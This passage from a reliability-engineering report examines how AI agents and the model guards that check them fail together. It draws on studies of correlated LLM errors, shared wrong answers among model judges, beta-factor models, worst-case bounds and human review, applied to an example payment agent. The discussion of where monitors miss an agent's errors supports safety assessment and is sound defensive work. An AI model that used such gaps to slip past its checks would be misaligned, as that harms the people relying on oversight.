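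Tests can also leak through the development process without entering the training data. Suppose 20 candidate guards are all exactly at the limit, and the company tries each of them on the same 1,000 payments. Each has a 5% chance of passing, and if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company should therefore write a separate set of test payments, keep it from the developers and use it only once, on the guard it has already chosen.

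## Finding out whether models fail together

The payment company needs to know how often its guard misses the agent's own mistakes, and tests on invented harmful payments may not show this. Suppose the guard misses 3 in 1,000 invented payments, but the agent makes most of its mistakes on smudged scans. If the guard has trouble with smudged scans too, it could miss half of the agent's real mistakes.

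### Why uneven difficulty makes programs fail together

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by asking separate teams to write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. They hoped the teams would make independent mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical reason to expect that the mistakes would not be independent.

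Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on demand x. Because the teams work separately, two programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over the operational profile is:

P(both fail) = Σ P(x) · θ(x)²

A variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so this becomes:

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate, and p² is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams had no contact. When one program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

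Suppose the payment company has two agents prepare every payment separately, each with the current agent's failure rates, which range from 0.05% on routine invoices to 20% on disputes. The correct calculation squares the rate within each class before averaging and gives 4.1 joint failures a year, nearly all of them on disputes. Squaring the overall average of 0.335% instead gives one joint failure in about nine years, which is too low by a factor of about 36.

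*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual, because engineers can rarely estimate the variance. To do so, they would need many teams to write the same program. For an AI agent, however, an assessor can estimate each task's difficulty by running the agent on it repeatedly.

### When two programs can do better than independence

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, so that each has its own pattern of difficulty. The joint failure rate is then:

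P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if both teams find the same demands hard. It is negative if each team does well where the other does badly, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

For example, the agent fails on 5% of invoice disputes over missing deliveries and 35% of those over contract terms. The two types are equally common, so it fails on 20% of disputes on average. If a second agent had the same failure rate on each type, both would fail on 6.25% of disputes, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. If the second agent's two rates were swapped, it would still fail on 20% of disputes on average, but both agents would fail on only 1.75%.

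*Testing diverse programs* applies the same reasoning to faults in the code, and treats two teams that are equally prone to each fault as the worst case. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that both models describe the average over randomly chosen pairs, so neither predicts how a particular pair will behave. A company that has already picked its agent and its guard has to measure how those two behave together.

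### Why retrying helps so little

If an agent fails, its owner may simply run it again. The formula then applies directly, with θ(x) as the agent's own chance of failing on task x. Take GPT-5's results on METR's longer tasks, and assume again that it always succeeds on a third of them, always fails on a third and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average failure rate is then 0.5, so independence predicts that five attempts all fail with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.03. The true figure is:

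1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5⁵ + 1/3 × 0 = 0.34

Even a thousand attempts would leave it at 0.33, because a third of the tasks never succeed.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they asked 15 small and medium-sized open models to estimate 529 quantities. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906. Almost no correlation remained after they subtracted the average error for each question and run. This means a model's answers to a question tended to be wrong in the same direction because they shared an error specific to that question, but otherwise varied almost independently.

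Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if each model's errors had cancelled out on every question. Letting the models debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so agreement after a debate is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Programs written by people and by AI agents

In the best-known test of independence, from 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs. They were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake,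 mainly in geometry.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five coding tools with a range of models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million random inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

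Programs from different tools still often failed together. Of the 158 such pairs whose failures Ron and colleagues could compare, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. A few other joint failures arose because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

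Majority votes still helped when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program caused 56% of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty program.

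Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve mostly small or older models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 65.9% of the remaining pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size.

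Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped far less between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash than between pairs of weak models.

### Two agents on 18,000 missions

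Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran the most direct test on agents. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 short retail and financial jobs, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The first agent handed its output to the second. Ordinary code, not a language model, decided whether each agent had broken a hard rule. Bhardwaj and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting results.

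The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the remaining 6,000. The table includes some rates calculated from the reported counts.

| | Same model | Different model, same vendor | Different model, different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent failed | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
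| Second agent failed | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both failed, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both failed, observed | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.5% |
| Second agent failed when the first had failed | 92.0% | 97.2% | 87.3% |
| Log odds ratio | 6.66 | 4.88 | 4.67 |

The log odds ratio measures how strongly the two agents' failures are associated, and is zero if the failures are independent. It fell clearly when the second agent ran a different model. The further difference between using a different model from the same vendor and one from another vendor was small enough to be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their prediction of a steady decline across the three columns failed. They tested only one alternative model from each vendor, so their result does not show that the vendor never matters.

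Some of the joint failures may have happened because a bad handoff spoiled the second agent's work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested two arrangements in which the agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Using different models for the agents again reduced the association between their failures in both arrangements.

One of these arrangements included a control, because two of its three workers always ran Mistral Small, whatever model the third one used. Those two both failed on 83–85% of the missions where either failed, and this overlap did not change significantly with the third worker's model in any of 15 comparisons. This makes it unlikely that the time of day or a change in the mix of tasks caused the main result. It also shows that the failures of two copies of a model overlap heavily even without a handoff.

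The row about missions where the first agent had failed is especially relevant to an owner choosing a backup. Ministral's failures were less strongly associated with the first agent's than a second Mistral Small's were, but Ministral failed so often that it was the worse backup. The second agent was doing its own part of the job rather than looking for errors, so the percentages in that row are not miss rates for a guard. They still suggest that the payment guard's limit of 0.3% may be hard to reach with a second language model.

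The models in the main test were small and failed on more than a third of their missions, so the exact percentages may not apply to better agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran 1,901 usable missions in which the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first. Grok failed on 1.7% of them and the second agent failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 33 missions, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. The second agent failed every time Grok did, though the handoff between them may explain part of this.

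The results also cannot separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of ability, because the replacement models differed in ability too. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest comparing two different models with the same failure rate, but have not done this.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Two models that fail on the same task may give different answers, which would alert anyone who compared them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

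Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. But Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 also gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An owner can't assume that two models are different just because they have different brand names.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different makers and architectures. This may be partly because better models no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with a very tempting wrong option. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models, but they measured which tests the programs failed, not which wrong answers the programs gave.

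Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models share wrong answers. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

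The vote scored higher than the average model, which scored 0.746, but lower than the four best models. If 15 models of that average accuracy had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote fell short of the best model partly because the weakest model, which scored 0.577, counted as much as the strongest.

### Panels of model judges

Shared errors also affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models. Adding judges does not easily fix this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as only two independent votes.

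Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. They write the chance that both accept a false claim as:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and φ, the phi coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. The experiments used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced φ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

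The formula also shows why a company should not choose a pair of judges on correlation alone. Two judges that each err on 20% of false claims, with φ = 0.3, err together on 8.8% of them. Two judges that each err on 5%, with φ = 0.5, err together on only 2.6%, even though their errors are more correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The payment company could ask its agent and guard whether an invoice is due and, separately, whether it is not. The method cannot find errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

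### Why pairs do not reveal the failures of a group

Suppose three agents attempt four tasks, each fails on two of them, and every pair fails together on exactly one. These facts fit two very different groups:

| | Agent A fails on | Agent B fails on | Agent C fails on | All three fail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | tasks 1 and 2 | tasks 1 and 3 | tasks 1 and 4 | task 1 |
| Group 2 | tasks 1 and 2 | tasks 2 and 3 | tasks 1 and 3 | no task |

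Two groups of three agents can match on every pairwise measure even though all three agents fail together on a quarter of the tasks in one group and never in the other. Pairwise measures therefore can't determine how often all the agents fail together, and Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this is true for any group of three or more. The rate at which all the models fail together also limits the accuracy of a vote, because a system that can only choose among the models' answers can't be right when they are all wrong.

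Chen measured how often 67 AI models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, with a confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. The simplest such statistical model was accurate for pairs of AI models but increasingly underestimated joint failure as the group grew.

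For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on 10 of them, or 12.7%. With only a few options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess the right one. The payment company should therefore test its agents on complete payments rather than on multiple-choice questions about payments.

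### How to measure dependence

To measure dependence, an assessor runs both components on the same tasks and counts how often both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, and neither fails. The assessor then compares the observed share of joint failures with the product of the two failure rates. The tasks should follow the operational profile, and the assessor should repeat the comparison within each task class. In the earlier example with two payment agents, the failures were independent within every class, and all the dependence came from differences between classes.

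Joint failures of an agent and its guard are rare, so the company should test the guard on as many of the agent's own mistakes as it can find. Collecting 1,000 mistakes would take roughly 300,000 simulated payments if about one payment in 300 is harmful.

The ratio of observed to expected joint failures can be misleading, because it can never exceed one divided by the larger failure rate. The ratio was close to its maximum for both pairs, although it was only 2.5 for two copies of Mistral Small and about 17 for the pair with Grok 4.5.

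The phi coefficient has a similar problem, because it can reach 1 only if both components fail equally often. If one agent fails on 5% of tasks, the other fails on 10%, and the first never fails alone, φ is only 0.69. In the main test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, φ was 0.75 for the two models from the same vendor and 0.82 for those from different vendors. The share of failures that overlapped, in the fifth row of their results above, was also lower for the same-vendor pair. Both measures were lower for that pair mainly because Ministral was a weaker model and failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma, so they are not good evidence that a different vendor makes joint failure more likely.

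Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore prefer the log odds ratio for comparing pairs:

log odds ratio = ln [(both fail × neither fails) / (only first fails × only second fails)]

They add ½ to each count so that the formula still works when a count is zero. Changing how often one component fails does not by itself change this ratio. They disclose that they chose to emphasise the ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had registered also showed less dependence between models from different vendors than between two copies of one model.

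The log odds ratio is unreliable when a count is close to zero. It was 7.3 for the pair with Grok, higher than for two copies of Mistral Small. But Grok never failed alone, so the value depends heavily on the added ½. The log odds ratio also doesn't measure how often both models fail together. A safety case needs the joint failure rate, with a confidence interval, or the guard's miss rate on the agent's mistakes.

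### Difficulty, shared mistakes and faulty answer keys

A high joint failure rate can have several causes, which call for different remedies. To find out how much of it comes from task difficulty, the assessor runs the components repeatedly and estimates each one's failure rate on every task. The assessor then multiplies the two rates for each task and averages the products. If the average matches the observed joint failure rate, differences between tasks explain the overlap, and the company can send the hard tasks to people. If the observed rate is higher than the average, something is linking the individual runs, such as a database outage or a bad handoff.

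A task's difficulty alone does not determine whether the components give the same wrong answer. If two agents misread an account number in different ways, comparing their answers stops the payment. If both rely on the same forged letter, they will enter the same wrong account number and the comparison will not detect the error. The assessor should therefore record what each component answered as well as whether it was right.

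Errors in the answer key make agents appear to fail together when both were right. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of tasks, independently, and the key is wrong on another 0.2%. When both agents answer one of those other tasks correctly, both are marked wrong. The measured joint failure rate is about 0.21%, which is 14 times the product of the two measured failure rates, even though the agents' real failures are independent.

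The Colombian law test had this problem and related ones. Of its ten hardest questions, two required a document the models had not received, one depended on a ruling too recent for them to know, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Grading software can have a similar effect if it misreads several models' answers in the same way. An early version of Chen's grader misstated Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

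Mistakes in the answer key probably don't explain most of the overlap in the models' failures. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

### What diversity still adds

Combining different models can help if they are about equally good. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best model. The mixed groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average and did better in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On mathematics problems, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

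When models were combined without matching their quality, their vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15, the average gap was 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on an easier set. Fortuna and Bertalanič reduced error by 6.6% when they mixed five models of similar accuracy, compared with using several copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made up of copies of the best model.

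Choosing the right model for each question would help more, but this is hard. Chen tried four automatic methods, and none did much better than always using the best overall model. One method used GPT-5 mini to choose, and it picked that model every time.

A safety check is simpler than a vote because it doesn't have to identify which model is right. It can stop the task whenever the models disagree. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so a rule that sent every disagreement to a lawyer would have missed errors on at most 1.6% of questions. However, the lawyer would have had to answer at least 67% of the questions. Using two good models instead of 15 would leave less to review but probably more undetected errors.

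Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests looking for a check that works in a different way, not just a different model. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the coding tool, model and programming language did not amount to a fundamentally different method. To check a change of bank details, the payment company could phone the supplier on a number it already has. A forged letter that fooled two language models would not affect that call unless the forger had also changed the number on file.

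## Calculating the reliability of several agents or checks in combination

If the payment company adds a phone call or a second model to its guard, it needs a failure rate for the whole arrangement. That rate depends on how often each part fails, how often parts fail together, and whether all of the parts, a majority or only one must work.

### A chain, a check and a vote

A chain works only if every step works. For example, one agent might read an invoice, another match it to an order and a third prepare the payment. If the steps fail independently, their success rates multiply:

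P(chain works) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Three steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a chain that succeeds 86% of the time.

A check has to catch another component's errors. An error gets through if the agent makes it and the check misses it:

P(error gets through) = f · m

Here f is the agent's failure rate and m is the share of the agent's errors that the check misses. The formula is exact if the assessor measures m on the agent's own errors. If m comes from some other set of errors, the formula relies on independence, as does multiplying the miss rates of two checks. Two checks that each miss 5% of errors would together miss 0.25% if they were independent.

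A majority vote among three agents fails if at least two of them fail. If each fails with probability f, independently, the formula is:

P(vote fails) = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

With f = 0.05, the vote fails 0.7% of the time. This figure counts every case with two wrong agents as a failure, even if their answers differ. A company that sends such cases to a person would have fewer failures.

### The beta-factor model

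Engineers usually allow for shared failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model divides each component's failure rate into a part that affects only that component and a part that makes all the components fail at once. The factor β is the fraction of the total failure rate that comes from the shared part.

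For three agents with the same failure rate f, the calculation is:

c = β · f

i = (f − c) / (1 − c)

P(vote fails) = c + (1 − c) · [3i²(1 − i) + i³]

Here c is the probability of a shared failure, and i is each agent's chance of failing when no shared failure occurs. If f = 0.05 and a fifth of failures are shared, c is 0.01 and i is about 0.040. The vote then fails 1.5% of the time, twice as often as with independent agents.

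The table applies the same method to all three arrangements, with a failure rate of 5% for every component.

| Share of failures that are shared (β) | Chain of three steps fails | Vote among three fails | Two checks both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared failures make a chain more reliable, because fewer tasks fail overall when several steps fail on the same one, but they make votes and double checks less reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore warn that multiplying failure rates overstates the reliability of redundant agents, although multiplying success rates gives a cautious estimate for a chain whose steps tend to fail together.

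In the model, a shared failure defeats every component, so its contribution to system failure is the same under any voting rule, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out. Extra checks don't reduce it either. If each check misses 5% of errors and half of those misses are shared, two checks together miss 2.56% and three miss 2.50%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 2.5%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proves this limit for AI auditors that share components with the agent they audit.

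### Finding a value for β

For hardware, engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training. It gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts β at about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher if the components share their environment, design or maintenance.

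Experience suggests that these values are too low even for hardware. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of 11% to 20% for types of equipment to which a standard handbook had assigned 5% to 7%.

An assessor has even less reason to use the checklist values for AI models. The method in IEC (2010) covers hardware-related failures, while two copies of a model share their entire design. It is better to estimate the shared part from tests in which both components attempt the same tasks:

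c = [P(both fail) − f₁ · f₂] / P(neither fails)

By this formula, shared causes account for about 98% of the second agent's failures in the data from Bhardwaj and colleagues when both agents ran the same model, and 89% when they ran models from different vendors. The models were small, and the handoff between the agents probably added to the overlap, but both figures are far above any on the hardware checklist.

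Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. If a forged letter fools two agents, the forgery is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both agents trust the letter. The company can't stop people from forging letters, but it can base one of its checks on other evidence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander list coupling factors for AI, including the model, the training data used for alignment, the tools, the guardrails and the hosting. An assessor can use the list to check which factors two agents share. Finding none doesn't prove that the agents fail independently, because the same tasks may still be hard for both.

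### Limits that hold under any dependence

If an assessor knows only the individual failure rates, probability theory still sets limits on the combination. A chain's success rate is at least:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if this is negative

When every step of a task must succeed, the success rate of the whole task is at most that of its weakest step. Adding a second check may not catch any more errors than the better check catches alone, because both may miss the same ones.

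| Arrangement | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps that each succeed 75% of the time | Succeeds 32% of the time | Never succeeds |
| Four steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time | Succeeds 99.6% of the time | Succeeds 99.6% of the time |
| Two checks that each miss 5% | Miss 0.25% | Miss 5% |
| Vote among three agents that each fail 5% of the time | Fails 0.7% of the time | Fails 7.5% of the time |

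If four steps each succeed on 75% of tasks, the chain could fail on every task, because each step could fail on a different quarter of them. When the steps are very reliable, however, assuming the worst case barely lowers the chain's calculated reliability, so the company can use the worst-case figure without studying whether the steps' failures are related.

In the worst case, a majority vote fails more often than a single agent. Suppose agents A, B and C attempt 1,000 tasks. A and B both fail on 25 of them, B and C on another 25, and A and C on another 25. Each agent fails on 50 tasks, but the vote fails on 75. The beta-factor model cannot represent this case, because its shared failures always affect all three agents.

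### A guarantee from measured joint results

Joint measurements narrow these limits. Suppose each of three agents fails on 5% of tasks, and each pair fails together on 2.5%. The vote's failure rate is then:

3 × 2.5% − 2t

Here t is the share of tasks on which all three fail. It could be anything from 0 to 2.5%, so the vote fails on between 2.5% and 7.5% of tasks. Once the assessor has measured t, they can calculate the vote's failure rate exactly.

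Bhardwaj and colleagues apply this idea to larger groups and allow for sampling error. Their method produces a certificate, meaning a success rate that the arrangement reaches with a stated confidence, whatever the dependence between its parts. It has four steps:

1. Run the agents on the same tasks and record which ones succeed.
2. Calculate how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds.
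3. Put a confidence interval around each rate, wide enough that all of the intervals are right at once with 95% confidence.
4. Among all the joint patterns of success and failure that fit those intervals, find the one in which the agents all succeed least often.

Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure on a task. Finding the worst set of probabilities for these combinations is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly.

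Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on 717 missions with four copies of the same model. All four copies succeeded on 53.28% of the missions. The guaranteed floor for this rate was 24.55% when calculated from only the rates for single agents and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, because the floor would have been 52.72% if the measured rates had been exact.

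An assessor who has run the whole arrangement on the same tasks can get a better lower bound by counting its successes. All four copies succeeded on 382 of the 717 missions, which gives a lower bound of about 0.50 with 95% confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve their linear program for cases where nobody has run the whole arrangement, for instance because different teams tested different combinations of its parts. Neither bound applies to a new model, a different mix of tasks or a different arrangement.

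They also warn against fitting a standard statistical model to the pairwise rates and using its prediction as the guarantee. In their simulations, three agents all succeeded together on 33% of missions, but a common model with the same individual and pairwise rates predicted 39%. A floor calculated from that model should have been at or below the true rate in 95% of simulations, but this happened in only 36% of them with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. More data made the result worse because the floor settled closer to the wrong value.

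### A vote among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a real vote in their study of chemical hazard codes. Software kept each code that a majority of the three models had reported. This software, the voter, can fail as well, so the formula becomes:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) · P(at least two agents fail)

Here v is the voter's failure probability. Adding agents can't bring the system's failure rate below v.

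The table shows the failures on chemicals with several codes, then the range of estimated failure rates for a mix in which 80% of chemicals have several codes and 20% have one.

| | Failures on chemicals with several codes | Estimated failure rate for the mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
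| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was much better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Two weak models can outvote a strong one. If Gemini fails on 10% of these chemicals and Qwen on 43%, independently, both fail on 4.3%, where they can outvote GPT-5-mini even if it is always right. The calculated range assumes that the voter fails 0.1% of the time. If it failed 5% of the time, the range would rise to 8.3–10.8%, little better than Gemini alone.

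If their failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would have been expected to both fail in about three runs, but this never happened. This is weak evidence that different models fail on different tasks, because the study used only nine chemicals, seven of them with several codes. All of Gemini's failures were on one of those seven and all of Qwen's were on three, so there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the failures were unrelated.

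When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once instead of every run, the range widened to 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote and 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is better.

They also varied the share of failures with a common cause, and this barely changed the result. However, they defined that share as a proportion of the strongest model's failures, and that model hardly ever failed. Their calculation therefore can't show what happens if a common cause makes the two weaker models fail but not the strongest.

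The vote's only observed failure happened when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The voter then kept a code only if both remaining models reported it, and one of them left a code out. An assessor should therefore test what a combination does when one of its parts is unavailable, and compare the combination with its best member instead of the average one.

### Splitting an integrity level

Carmakers have a rule for building a function with a high integrity level from parts with lower ones. No Magic, which makes engineering software, lists the permitted splits in its documentation:

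| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and no level |
| C | B and A, or C and no level |

If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original level.

The split is valid only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, each part has to meet the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). ISO says the same part of the automotive standard covers both these splits and the analysis of dependent failures.

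Lohn puts level B at about 10⁻⁷ failures an hour and level D at about 10⁻⁸, so the rule credits a pair of level B parts with only a tenfold improvement over one. The pair would still just reach level D if a tenth of each part's failures were shared. If 89% were shared, as between the small models from different vendors, the pair would fail almost as often as one part alone.

Two language models therefore shouldn't share a high level in this way without strong evidence about their joint failures. The "D and no level" split suits an agent better. It places the whole requirement on the guard and none on the agent, as Morikawa and Matsubara propose for learned components.

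### A second model or a simple rule

A check that contains no AI model can support a stronger argument. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component A, which presumably has faults, and a component B that is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, give the resulting limit:

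P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

Multiplication is safe here even though the two components might tend to fail on the same demands. If B is perfect, it works on every demand on which A fails. If B is not perfect, the formula uses the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. An assessor who is 99% confident that a rule is perfect can therefore claim that it reduces the agent's dangerous failures by a factor of 100.

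An assessor might be 99% confident that a rule comparing an account number with the supplier's verified record is perfect, but nobody could be that confident about a language model. Even a perfect rule of this kind would stop only payments to misread account numbers, so it would not catch an invoice that is not due. It also works only if the agent has no permission to edit the verified record.

A payment limit is even simpler, but it reduces the size of the losses instead of their number. If the agent can't pay more than €5,000 without approval, it can still make 33.5 harmful payments a year, but none of them will cost €500,000.

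A second model is still useful for checks that no rule can do, such as spotting a suspicious letter. The company should credit it only with the agent's errors that it catches in tests.

### Handing over to a person

Ghanem and Al-Bander count a person who repeats a check as independent of the agent's components, because a human reviewer shares none of the agent's software. But the person may find the same cases hard as the agent does, and also makes other mistakes. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest treating a reviewer as one more component with a failure probability, although they did not test this.

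Suppose a guard flags suspicious payments and a clerk decides whether to release them. The share of harmful payments that gets through is:

m + (1 − m) · h

Here m is the share of harmful payments that the guard misses, and h is the share of flagged harmful payments that the clerk wrongly approves. If the guard misses 0.3% and the clerk wrongly approves 2% of those flagged, which is HEART's nominal error rate for a routine task, 2.3% of harmful payments get through. Even if the guard missed nothing, 2% would still get through, far more than the 0.3% the company can allow when the agent handles every payment.

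The clerk's error rate may also depend on the guard. If the guard wrongly flags 2% of good payments, the clerk receives about 200 false alarms and 33 harmful payments a year. A clerk who finds that six out of seven warnings are false may start to approve flagged payments by habit. The opposite habit is automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine suggests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists automation bias and unclear escalation paths among the human conditions that affect whether anyone catches a technical failure.

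The company can reduce this problem by giving the clerk new evidence and less discretion. A clerk who has to phone the supplier gets information that neither model had. If an account number doesn't match the verified record, the software can refuse the payment and not let the clerk override the refusal.

### The proposal for three certified layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that an agent needs three separately certified layers of protection. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home:

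- The user layer checks the plan against instructions and policies before the robot starts, for example whether it would disturb residents during rest periods.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions allow the plan, for example whether a room is closed for a medical procedure.
- The functional layer supervises each movement, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

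Each layer covers a different danger, so none backs up another, and the robot is safe only if all three work. With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the robot is safe at least 77.0% of the time however the layers' failures are related, and 78.7% of the time if they are independent. If each layer removes plans that the next one would probably have failed on, the later two might succeed 94% and 96% of the time on what they receive. The robot is then safe 85.7% of the time, so about one run in seven is still unsafe.

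One of the paper's formulas gives an upper limit on safety, which the paper mistakenly calls a lower limit. The formula adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the worst-case figure, but leaves out the correction for cases where all three layers fail. In the paper's example, it gives 83.0%, while the exact formula gives 82.6%.

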